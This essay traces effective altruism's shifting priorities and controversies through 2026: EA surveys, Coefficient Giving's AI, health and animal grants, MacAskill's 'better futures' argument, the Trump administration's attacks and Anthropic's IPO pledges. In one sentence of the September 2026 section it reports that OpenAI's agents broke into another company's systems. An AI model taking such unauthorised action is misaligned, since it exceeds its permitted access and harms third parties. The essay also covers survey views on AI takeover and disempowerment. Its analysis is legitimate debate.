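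The evidence from those years is mixed. Anthropic had a working chatbot in the summer of 2022 and did not release it, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, and Anthropic's chatbot followed in March 2023, so its restraint gained very little time. In September 2023, however, Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter precautions to more dangerous capabilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable policies within eight months. This supports the claim that a careful company can influence its rivals, though each company wrote its own policy and can rewrite it. The defence is weakest for the founding of OpenAI, which added a major competitor when Google had few others.

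### Who decides for humanity

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp had already criticised the movement's power in *Democratising Risk* (2021), which argued that most research on existential risk followed a "techno-utopian approach" combining the total view, strong longtermism and the hope that technology will transform human beings. Few people hold all three beliefs, but the beliefs affect what counts as a catastrophe, since Bostrom's definition includes a future in which a contented humanity never develops advanced technology. Cremer and Kemp thought it undemocratic for a small and unrepresentative group to make such choices for everyone who would bear the risks.

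Cremer and Kemp also argued that the approach could itself be dangerous, because people who believe that everything is at stake may accept mass surveillance or emergency powers, which can be abused. Small groups of officials and scientists have often taken the greatest risks, while ordinary citizens, given time and information, tend to be more cautious. They wanted the public to help decide which risks are acceptable. In a post about the paper, Cremer wrote that some senior scholars had worried that people who criticised the movement's leading figures would lose their funding. She called for many smaller funders and better protection for whistleblowers.

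A common reply is that public control might make matters worse, because voters often neglect rare disasters. That neglect is one reason philanthropists pay to study them. Shulman and Thornley's calculation for the United States also shows that the case for prevention does not need the techno-utopian beliefs, and they accept that democratic governments should spend only what citizens would support. Effective altruists also invite criticism, and in 2022 they ran a contest with prizes for it. This reply is limited, because the same few donors paid for the work and for much of the criticism. Karnofsky stayed out of the contest because he funded its organisers. These replies are good reasons to study extinction before a majority asks for it, but they do not explain why so few people should control the money, given what FTX showed can happen when one of them is dishonest.

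Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once supported longtermism, made a more hostile argument in a 2024 paper. They coined the term "TESCREAL" for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Followers of the first four broadly hope to use technology to overcome human limits or to spread intelligence through space. Gebru and Torres argue that the seven ideologies share members and funders, descend from twentieth-century eugenics, and drive the race to build human-level AI. In their view, people who promise utopia from AI and people who warn of extinction both treat superintelligence as the thing that matters, while workers and marginalised groups bear the harms now.

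Some of the connections to eugenics are real. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also a prominent eugenicist. Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, and his 2002 survey listed "dysgenic pressures" among possible threats, though he thought they would probably act too slowly to matter. In January 2023 he apologised for a racist email he had written in the 1990s.

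But a belief's history does not settle whether it is true, and people who share friends and donors can want opposite things. The label covers Yudkowsky, who wants to stop the development of more powerful AI, investors who want to speed it up and despise effective altruism, and people who mainly buy malaria nets. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who defend transhumanism from the left, replied in 2023 that people who use the term treat a loose set of overlapping ideas as a conspiracy. Gebru and Torres are more persuasive on engineering, where they argue that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, and that companies should instead build tools for well-defined tasks. Many people who fear extinction would agree, since Karnofsky had early on preferred tools to agents because of a similar worry.

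### Whether talk of extinction diverts attention

When the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models in March 2023, Gebru and three colleagues replied that its letter focused on imagined future dangers. They wanted rules about harms that companies were already causing, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent, and the spread of synthetic media. That October, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies through a fellowship programme. Critics feared that the advisers would steer lawmakers towards focusing on the risk of extinction. The programme's defenders said that Congress badly needed technical staff and that the offices chose and directed the fellows.

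Swoboda and colleagues found little sign of diversion in the laws and orders they examined. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the public's reaction more directly, using three survey experiments that showed 10,800 people in Britain and the United States different kinds of headlines about AI. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. These experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry to divide. They are weaker evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe divert legislators' time or donors' money, which are limited.

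Companies may also find it convenient to talk about distant dangers. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that governments should license the most powerful AI models, and he signed a statement that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A month later TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials in 2022 not to treat general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the law they were drafting.

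## 2024 to 2026: What effective altruists now put first

How much effective altruists favor preventing extinction over other causes depends on the measure. The movement's members rate AI and global poverty about equally. In 2025 its largest grantmaker gave similar sums to preventing catastrophes and to helping people and animals now. Its main source of career advice has made AI its top priority.

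### What members say

About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 EA Survey, on a five-point scale from "not any resources" to "top priority". AI risks and global health and poverty tied for first, each rated a top or near-top priority by about 70 per cent of respondents. Slightly more gave the highest rating to AI (35 per cent) than to global health (30 per cent). Biosecurity was close behind. Animal welfare joined the leading group for the first time, with 21 per cent calling it a top priority. According to Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, only 19 per cent put mental health at or near the top, and opinion on climate change was split. At least half of respondents wanted every cause on the list to get significant resources.

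Asked how they would divide the movement's resources, respondents said on average that they would give about 37 per cent to helping people in the near term, 35 per cent to longtermist causes (which for this question included all global catastrophic risks) and 24 per cent to animals. People who considered themselves highly engaged would give the largest share, 38.9 per cent, to longtermist causes and 29.6 per cent to people in the near term. The less engaged would give 29.7 per cent to longtermist causes and 45.8 per cent to people in the near term.

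Members may change their minds as they learn more, or those who care most about poverty may drift away. There is good evidence that many change their minds. Rethink Charity found in the 2019 survey that 42 per cent of respondents had switched causes since joining. Of those, 57 per cent had moved away from global poverty and 54 per cent towards the long-term future and catastrophic risks. But people who leave the movement rarely answer its surveys, so the figures don't measure how many left because of its priorities.

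Concern about AI has grown without a rise in longtermism. Between 2022 and 2024, the average rating of AI rose, while agreement that the very long-term future is the most important consideration fell very slightly. This fits Scott Alexander's point that people can fear AI out of concern for themselves. Still, respondents who agreed with the longtermist statement tended to rate AI higher, and those who rated AI highly gave almost twice as much to longtermist causes as those who did not.

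### Where the money goes

In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025, its highest total so far. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives the sums for those two causes. The rest of the table comes from its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026) and *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026).

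| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety and security | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $65 million | over $150 million part-way through the year |
| Global health and wellbeing, including farm animals | over $400 million | $1 billion for GiveWell's recommendations, plus other grants |

In 2024, the AI grants came to $168 million and the biosecurity grants to $30 million. AI received about a third of the 2025 total, up from 15 per cent in 2017, and AI and biosecurity together received about two-fifths of the 2025 total. The last row includes campaigns to build more housing in rich countries, as well as grants to help the poor and farm animals. If Coefficient Giving had given 24 per cent of its 2025 money to animals, matching the survey's average, that would have taken over half of the money in that row.

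Berger used to run the global health grants and doubted that AI risk was as important or as tractable as his colleagues thought. He kept expecting AI progress to slow, but by March 2026 he regarded fast progress as the default. That is a good reason to think the problem is urgent, but it isn't much evidence about whether grants can solve it. In his letter, he also warned that AI giving might not grow dramatically in 2026. Then, in August alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to AI work, more than in all of 2025.

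The funder has changed how it makes decisions so that it can spend that fast. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after first speaking with the funder, the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman received an initial $10 million for an institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. The largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, supports Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. Speed matters if AI may transform the world within a few years, but quick decisions leave less time to find flaws in projects whose results are hard to measure.

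Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 because it wanted to advise donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. It turned its programmes into funds open to any large donor, and chose the word "coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever stands next to it (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It still picks causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given over $300 million by the time of the change, mostly for global health, so attracting more of them may shift the organisation's spending away from AI.

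### Careers and the movement's identity

In April 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would concentrate on helping people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. For years it had ranked AI as the most pressing problem while also advising people on many others. Its leaders now thought that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and that far too few people were working to make it go well. They kept the older articles on other subjects but directed most new effort to AI.

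If AGI arrives that soon, a student who spends ten years qualifying for an AI job will be too late, so there is a case for reaching students quickly. But focusing on AI disadvantages people who have not yet chosen a cause. Many effective altruists first learned to compare problems from 80,000 Hours, and someone well suited to vaccine research is now less likely to hear about that field there.

Organisations working on other causes still recruit. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports that its research team grew from 38 to 79 people in two years, and Animal Advocacy Careers has helped people get placements at the European Commission. But the route into full-time work is much larger in AI safety. MATS, a training programme that began with five fellows, now takes cohorts of around 100 several times a year, and says that over 80 per cent of its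 alumni work full time on AI safety and security.

Many of these recruits do not think of themselves as effective altruists. In *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, Olvera (2026) argues that AI safety is becoming a separate movement, because it has its own training programmes and people join out of concern about AI. She also thinks that people who consider extinction more likely than not are a loud minority in the field. She relies mainly on the people she knows, so her estimate of the minority's size is uncertain. If she is right about the separation, surveys of effective altruists miss many people who work on AI risk, and the two movements' priorities could diverge further.

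The Centre for Effective Altruism does not want the movement to become an AI movement. Its head, Zachary Robinson, told AFP that AI safety "gets the most emphasis right now" but that it would be false to equate it with effective altruism (*Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story*, 2026). He added that global health and development had received much more money than AI for many years.

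He is right about the past, as in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave global health nearly three times as much as AI. The claim is doubtful for 2025, when Coefficient Giving spent $351 million on AI and GiveWell committed $418 million from all its donors, including Coefficient Giving. In 2026 GiveWell expects to commit about $1 billion, and Coefficient Giving alone expects to commit more than that to AI. Global health may still receive more than AI once all donors are counted, but probably not much more.

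### What AI safety leaders fear

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting, surveyed the people due to attend, and 59 agreed to share their answers publicly. Their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5 to 95 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent. Half of them gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2033. The survey defined AGI as systems able to do over 90 per cent of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people.

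The median AI expert in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100. This is hard to compare with the 2026 figure, because the 2026 question also covered a future in which people survive but are disempowered. One respondent put extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, and thought disempowerment might not be bad. The respondents may also have chosen this work because they were already worried.

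Respondents also rated whether each problem should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI scored −0.14. The highest score, +0.78, went to work against people who use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more of it. When respondents could name up to three kinds of work that needed significantly more money or staff, only 15 per cent chose technical safety research, which came tenth out of 14. Advocacy and policy were near the top.

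They could still have been worried about misaligned AI, because the question was about the next dollar or employee, and misaligned AI already gets a large share of both. Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less. Some people may have assumed a fixed budget, where more for one risk means less for another, while others may have imagined a larger one.

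A critic in the movement complained that the organisers had promoted essays about AI-enabled takeovers to the same people they were surveying. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon determined which essays were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading the essays. Either way, the survey covered 59 people who share a social circle, so it is better evidence of how opinion in that circle is changing than of which dangers are greatest.

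### Survival or a better future

The same respondents wanted more work on "better futures" (+0.51). The phrase comes from *Better Futures*, an essay series that William MacAskill published with the research group Forethought in August 2025, with some essays co-written by Fin Moorhouse. MacAskill argues that longtermists have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good its future will be if it does.

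He treats the expected value of the future as the chance of survival multiplied by the share of the best achievable value that humanity would reach if it survived. If the chance of survival is 80 per cent and a surviving humanity would reach 10 per cent of that value, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.08. Guaranteeing survival would raise it to 0.1, a gain of 0.02. Making the surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 0.8, a gain of 0.72, which is 36 times as much.

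MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a peaceful and rich future could still lose most of its value through a single moral mistake. Prosperous societies have kept slaves, and today they keep billions of animals in factory farms. A future society might make an equally serious mistake, such as mistreating conscious machines or misusing the resources of other star systems. The losses from several mistakes can also multiply. If the value of the future is the product of four factors and humanity gets each of them half right, it achieves 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 per cent, of the possible value.

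People today can affect this only if their influence lasts, which MacAskill thinks is possible because advanced AI could fix laws and values in place. He therefore recommends work on preventing a small group from taking power, on the values that companies give to AI systems, on rights for digital minds, and on rules for settling space.

The ratio of 36 depends heavily on the 10 per cent, as the other rows of this table show.

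| Chance of survival | Share of possible value if humanity survives | Gain from guaranteeing survival | Gain from the best possible future |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 80% | 90% | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| 5% | 10% | 0.095 | 0.045 |

There is more to gain from raising whichever is lower, humanity's chance of survival or the percentage of its potential that a surviving future would achieve. Someone who thinks a free and comfortable society would be nearly as good as anything possible should therefore put survival first, as should the most pessimistic respondent to the 2026 survey, who gave humanity a 5 per cent chance of avoiding extinction or disempowerment. But at the survey's median of 75 per cent, if a surviving future would achieve 10 per cent of its potential, raising that to 100 per cent would gain 27 times as much as guaranteeing survival.

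The comparison also leaves out how much anyone can change either factor. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point, from 80 to 81 per cent, adds 0.001. Raising the achieved share by one point, from 10 to 11 per cent, adds 0.008, which is eight times as much, not 36. A given sum of money does more good when spent on survival if it buys more than eight times as many points of survival as of achieved share, but nobody has measured how many points of either it would buy.

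Survival may be easier to influence. Extinction is permanent, but the effects of improving institutions may fade because later generations can replace a constitution, whether it is good or bad. MacAskill replies that AI could end their ability to make such changes, but this is a forecast about a technology nobody has built. People who survive and have time to think may also work out for themselves how to live well. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt this, because people may never agree on what is right and may not want to do it even if they know.

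People with very different values can cooperate to prevent extinction, but they disagree about what the best future would be. A programme to shape humanity's values invites Cremer and Kemp's earlier complaint that a small group is deciding for everyone. Work against AI-enabled dictatorship avoids much of this problem, since almost everybody would be worse off under one. It also appeals to people who care only about those now alive, and so have little reason to care how much of its potential humanity achieves in a million years.

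### The case for people and animals now

Effective altruists who put global health first can point to people who certainly exist and to tested methods. More than four million children under five die each year in poorer countries. The death rate there is 40.8 per 1,000 births, compared with 5.1 in rich countries, so 87.5 per cent of the children who die would live if they had a rich country's conditions. Donors can buy only parts of those conditions. In a large randomised trial, giving everyone in a community the antibiotic azithromycin cut child deaths by about 14 per cent, and Coefficient Giving is spending $6.3 million to bring the drug to infants in Burkina Faso. It is also paying to add iron to flour in India, at about 17 cents per person per year.

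GiveWell estimates that the donations it has directed will save about 340,000 lives. Researchers can check this estimate with further trials, which they cannot do for estimates of what work on extinction risk achieves.

Because budgets have grown, each additional dollar does less good. GiveWell used to fund programmes at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, but in 2026 it began to accept programmes that were 6 times as cost-effective. Coefficient Giving has doubled the most it will pay for a year of healthy life, to $100. To match that rate for people now alive, $1 billion spent on AI safety would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.003 percentage points, assuming they have 40 years left on average.

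Dalva, an EA Forum user, criticised the $1 billion for GiveWell, arguing that over ten years donations to AI, biosecurity and several other causes would do much more good. Another user replied that Coefficient Giving has far more than $1 billion to give away, so the money for health may not have come out of the AI budget. That is plausible for 2026, because both budgets grew and the AI grants are limited more by staff time than by money. The argument will not hold if money becomes scarce again, and Berger acknowledges that the organisation still has to trade some budgets off against others.

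The prospect of advanced AI has also become a reason to spend on health sooner. Coefficient Giving and its main donors think safe and powerful AI could make the world so rich that fewer people would need charity later, so money saved for the future might do less good than money spent now. Their main reason for giving more, however, is that they expect much more money to come, including what Anthropic's founders have pledged, and want charities to be ready to use it. They accept in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) that the money may never arrive, since it depends on volatile assets and on how much their owners give to these causes. Charities that have expanded may then have to shrink again.

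Effective altruists who put animals first point to how many there are to help. Roughly 145 billion animals live on factory farms, about 18 for every person alive, and very little charity reaches them. Campaigns have also produced verifiable results. Companies have met 92 per cent of their promises to stop using eggs from caged hens by 2024 or earlier, though campaigners expect the rate to fall as later deadlines pass. Berger estimates that Coefficient Giving's grants have improved the lives of more than 3 billion farm animals.

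Estimates of such totals can differ widely. In 2025 France's largest chicken producer promised better conditions for its two main brands, and the group that had campaigned for this estimated that the promise would cover up to 400 million chickens a year. Coefficient Giving estimated that this promise and a similar one by Germany's largest retailer would together cover about 165 million a year. Even the lower figure is very large, but how it compares with saving children or preventing extinction depends on how much a chicken can suffer.

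### Dividing money among worldviews

Coefficient Giving makes grants without trying to settle all these disputes first. It can compare a vaccine with a campaign against lead paint by the healthy years or income each adds. It finds such calculations much less useful for work against bioterrorism, where it relies more on judgment. To divide money between causes it cannot compare, it has long used worldview diversification, which Holden Karnofsky explained in a 2016 post for Open Philanthropy.

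A worldview in this sense is a set of debatable beliefs that favours certain kinds of giving. One example is the belief that future generations matter most, another is that donors should stick to well-tested help for people alive today, and a third is that animals' suffering counts for nearly as much as humans'. Diversifying means giving a substantial amount to the best work according to each worldview that seems plausible, even if the best work under one worldview would do far more good by that worldview's standards.

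Suppose a donor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the longtermist worldview is right. If it is, an AI grant does 100 units of good, and otherwise it does 0.1. A health grant does 1 unit either way. The AI grant's expected value is 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 10.09 units, so a donor who maximises expected value would give everything to AI, even though she thinks longtermism is probably wrong. A donor who split her money in proportion to her confidence in each worldview would give a tenth of it to AI.

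Karnofsky preferred the second approach for several reasons. The best grants in any field run out, so a very large funder gains less and less by putting everything into one field. Working in several fields builds knowledge that will be useful if the funder changes its mind. It also gives more people a reason to support the organisation. Finally, he imagined people with the different worldviews making an agreement before they knew which of them would have the most money or the best opportunities. He thought they might well agree to share, much as people insure one another against bad luck.

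Someone who accepts expected value reasoning can object that the calculation already includes diminishing returns, and that diversifying more than they justify means knowingly doing less good. This objection is stronger the more one trusts the estimate of 100 units in the example. Earlier parts of the debate give reasons to distrust it, but those are reasons to correct the estimate, and giving each worldview a fixed share is a crude way to do that.

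In 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere pointed out that fixed budgets can also lead one organisation to value the same things at different rates. Suppose, to use invented figures, that its health team values a year of healthy human life as much as sparing hens 1,000 years in cages, while its animal team values it as much as sparing them 10. The health team turns down a change to its grants that would lose one healthy year and spare hens 900 years in cages. The animal team turns down a change that would gain two healthy years and add 22 years in cages for hens. Together, the two changes would have gained people one healthy year and spared hens 878 years in cages. The teams could fix this by trading with each other, but someone has to notice the opportunity and allow the trade.

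It is also unclear who should get a share. A rule that counts worldviews would give longtermists twice the money if they split into those who want to prevent extinction and those who want a better future, though they would have no obvious right to it. In practice a few leaders and donors decide, and they do not always reason alike. Berger sees GiveWell's safe, well-tested programmes as modestly valuable in their own right as diversification. The colleague who wrote the July 2026 announcement with him thinks ordinary cost-effectiveness comparisons already account for the programmes' advantages.

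## September to December 2026: The Trump administration's attack and the Anthropic fortunes

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name, because some of the people calling for slower AI development had ties to it. Two months later Anthropic's stock market debut made many of the same people extremely rich, at least on paper. Critics on the right and the left asked whether people with so much money in AI could be trusted to judge how dangerous it is.

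### From a resignation to a memo

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of building a language model. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that their staff sincerely feared AI could kill everyone before 2030. According to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within ten years above 10 per cent, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Both men added that current models could not cause extinction.

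Later that week Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, so that people would have time to learn how to control it. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind broadly agreed. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems that summer, which made the warnings harder to dismiss. But on 14 September President Trump told the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, "The whole thing is a hoax," as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. At about the same time the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, and one of its under secretaries, Emil Michael, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology.

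The administration already had a quarrel with Anthropic. Singer, in *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, recalls that in February the company refused to lift its restrictions on using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that work without human intervention. Forlini (2026), in *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, adds that officials feared losing ground to China and hurting a stock market that AI companies had driven up. Effective altruism was also an easy target because most of its members lean left.

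On 24 September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*, described a memo that was circulating inside the White House. They had obtained a copy and wrote that its author, whom they did not name, was a political adviser to Trump who does not work for the White House. AFP later called it "a White House memo". The memo is therefore evidence of what some of Trump's allies wanted him to believe, not a statement of government policy, although the Defense Department's posts were official.

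The adviser listed Amodei and his sister Daniela among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei denies being a member, and Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she doesn't identify with the term. Both had early ties to the movement, though. Amodei signed Giving What We Can's pledge as a little-known graduate student and is still listed at number 43 on its register. Madata's *Η Anthropic, η «υπόσχεση του 10%» και ο Αποτελεσματικός Αλτρουισμός*, which relays a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that at least 50 current and former Anthropic employees, executives and investors have also signed the pledge. Effective altruism has no formal membership, so someone can be close to it for years and still truthfully deny belonging to it.

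### A funded campaign?

David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, argued that groups linked to effective altruism form a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. The conservative blogger DataRepublican set out the evidence for a campaign. Prominent Democrats, AI executives and safety researchers repeated Coxon's post almost at once. People on X then traced the funding of AI-risk organisations, including METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and repeatedly found effective altruists.

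The funding exists, and Coefficient Giving publishes much of it. It shows who pays for research and advocacy, but it doesn't show that anyone was paid to express a fear they did not have. Coxon is a particularly poor example, because he left Anthropic after four months and his shares needed six to vest, so he kept none of them, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. An AI company has little to gain from a senior employee announcing that it does not know how to control its next products, even if it might like people to think its products are powerful.

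The public's fear predates Coxon. Singer cites an Ipsos poll from March in which 66 per cent of American adults agreed that AI development should slow down. In a Politico poll that Forlini reports, 63 per cent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. Years of funded advocacy may have contributed to these results, and the polls don't measure how large the risk is. But they suggest that attacking one small movement will not end the worry.

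### A cult?

The memo portrays effective altruism as a fringe, cultish group, and the New York Post called it a "wacky cult". Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism* offers as evidence that the movement attracts science students, clusters around San Francisco, has very rich patrons and predicts an apocalypse. The article also lists opinions that most readers will find repellent or bizarre. Singer has said that newborn infants do not have the same claim to life as self-aware people. In 2015 MacAskill and Amanda Askell, now a philosopher at Anthropic, wrote that killing predators such as lions could reduce animal suffering.

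Singer complained that the memo had used the same method, bringing up his most controversial statements on other subjects without giving his reasons for them or showing that they had influenced the movement. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, told AFP that effective altruism has no leader or spokesperson.

Cults control their members and punish them for leaving, and none of this evidence is about control. People can reject everything Singer has written about infants and still buy malaria nets on GiveWell's advice. A milder complaint is better supported. Some of the movement's funders, AI researchers and company founders have shared houses, married one another and paid for one another's work, and such a close group can be slow to notice its own mistakes, as it was with Bankman-Fried.

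### Shrimp and future people before families?

The memo accused effective altruists of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". DataRepublican used figures from Rethink Priorities to claim that 32 shrimp, or three chickens, have the same moral weight as one human, but conceded that the researchers do not present the figures as ratios of absolute worth.

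The concession matters because the figures estimate how intense an animal's pleasure and pain can be, so they compare equal periods of experience, not whole lives. If a shrimp lives for six months and a person for 80 years, the person has 160 times as much experience, and the 32 shrimp become more than 5,000. Many people will think that is still far too few. But farms kill at least 400 billion shrimp a year, so their suffering could be a serious problem even if each one counts for very little.

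In October Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a line from Amodei's 2010 post for GiveWell's blog. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that Amodei had called an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". The line sounds cold, but a donor choosing between a programme that mostly saves adults and one that mostly saves babies has to weigh those deaths against each other somehow, even if only by counting them equally.

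Singer answered the charge by describing what effective altruists do with their money. He pointed to the lives that GiveWell expects its donors to save, and to the 2024 survey, in which members on average wanted 61 per cent of the movement's resources to go to people and animals in the near term and 35 per cent to longtermist causes. The Spanish version of his article wrongly presents these as percentages of members, but the correct figures support him just as well. In December he told the Associated Press that it was "a complete mischaracterization" to say the movement is all about AI safety and slowing AI down (Mint's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement*). He has often complained that some members pay too much attention to extinction, so he was not defending his own priorities here.

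The memo's "over" is wrong, because the principle is that foreigners and future people count equally. But if each of 100 trillion future people counts as much as each person alive now, the interests of future people will usually outweigh those of present people, and strong longtermists accept this. The definition of effective altruism covers only the resources that people have set aside for doing good, so it does not require parents to neglect their children.

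### Does slowing AI help China?

The administration argues that effective altruists' approach to AI would let China overtake the United States, an objection that does not depend on what effective altruists are like. Yáñez-Richards (2026), in *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA*, reports that Trump also called opposition to data centres a conspiracy that benefits only China, and that Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, compared the obsession with AI safety to Marxism-Leninism.

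If American companies slow down and Chinese ones do not, China will gain ground. Singer accepts that no country wants to fall behind, and that the hard part is slowing AI everywhere. Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council in September that no state or company could manage the risks alone, and they supported international safeguards. But Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. That leaves only a slowdown by American companies alone, which makes the objection about China harder to answer.

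The objection also assumes that whoever builds superintelligent AI first can control it. If nobody can, an American system would be as dangerous to Americans as a Chinese one, and there would be no advantage in building it first. How much weight to give competition with China therefore depends on how likely a loss of control is, and calling the danger a hoax does not settle that. Coxon thought companies were using exaggerated fears of China, and of one another, to justify going faster.

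### The Economist's objection

The Economist put effective altruism on its cover in early October. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an editorial that the Hindustan Times also carried, called the official attacks "too crude". It praised the movement's charitable roots and its success in predicting rapid progress in AI, and said that many recent AI incidents resembled scenarios from effective altruist blogs years earlier.

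One of their two main worries was about margins of error. They argued that nobody can reliably weigh the interests of billions of people, let alone those of people in a distant future whose population and technology are unknown. Yet extinction is so bad that, in crude arithmetic, even a small chance of it outweighs the suffering of people today.

This is a good objection to estimates that rely on 10<sup>24</sup> future people, but it is weaker against someone like Hubinger. If there is a 10 per cent chance of everyone dying within ten years, that means 800 million expected deaths among people now alive, and still 8 million if his estimate is 100 times too high. But he cannot say how many of those deaths a given grant or a six-month delay would prevent, and the margin of error on that number is as wide as the editors claim.

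They also wrote that an argument with an intolerable conclusion must contain a faulty step. Such a conclusion is a sensible reason to check the argument, but it will not always identify the mistake, because Beckstead and Thomas proved that every way of ranking long shots has some consequence that most people would reject.

The editors' other worry was power. People who believe they act for all of humanity, including trillions not yet born, may stop caring about the rights and opinions of their neighbours. The editors mentioned the French Revolution and Lenin, though they did not expect similar violence from effective altruists. They feared that control of AI would give a few people great power, and that many effective altruists in Silicon Valley think only they can be trusted with it. A small group of people can pursue a single wrong goal, just as effective altruists worry a machine might.

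Coxon had made a similar complaint from the inside. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood the danger but had joined the race because they believed nobody else would act responsibly, and he called this a "hubristic gamble" that no private company should take. Amodei has, however, asked for laws that would bind his own company, and he published principles for them on 30 November. Until such laws exist, he and a few other executives make the decisions, and the flotation also gave Anthropic's founders far more money to allocate.

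### The flotation and the pledges

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November. The offer price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. CNBC described the listing as the largest initial public offering in history, according to UA.News' *Anthropic shares rise 8% after volatile Nasdaq debut*.

The seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to an Associated Press article on KSL. Anthropic also plans to put 5 per cent of its shares into a new Public Benefit Fund. The fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a charity, so it can pay people directly as well as support non-profits. Anthropic has said the fund will not use its shares for lobbying or political donations. Employees can also donate shares and have Anthropic match them, at three to one under a scheme for early recruits.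 About half of the staff take part.

Anthropic estimates that all these commitments together amount to roughly 20 per cent of its shares (Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*), which could be worth as much as $300 billion at the offer price. By comparison, Coefficient Giving has directed a little over $8 billion since 2014.

Much of the money may go to causes that effective altruists would not choose. Anthropic's main example for the fund is helping people whose jobs AI affects, and at least one founder planned to give to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for American children. Singer hopes the new donors will address extreme poverty, which affects about 800 million people, and factory farming. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal welfare work.

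### Why the sums are uncertain

Anthropic's share price fell to $73.85 on 25 November and reached a record $122.18 on 3 December (CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*). The table shows how these changes affect the value of the pledges. The value of 5 per cent of the company also depends on whether one counts only existing shares or includes those that employees and investors have a right to receive later.

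| | Share price | Founders' 80% | 5% of existing shares | 5% of all possible shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83 | $112 billion | $55 billion | $75 billion |
| Low, 25 November | $73.85 | $100 billion | $49 billion | $67 billion |
| Record, 3 December | $122.18 | $165 billion | $81 billion | $110 billion |

The founders' pledge thus gained about $65 billion on paper in eight days, and it could lose as much just as quickly.

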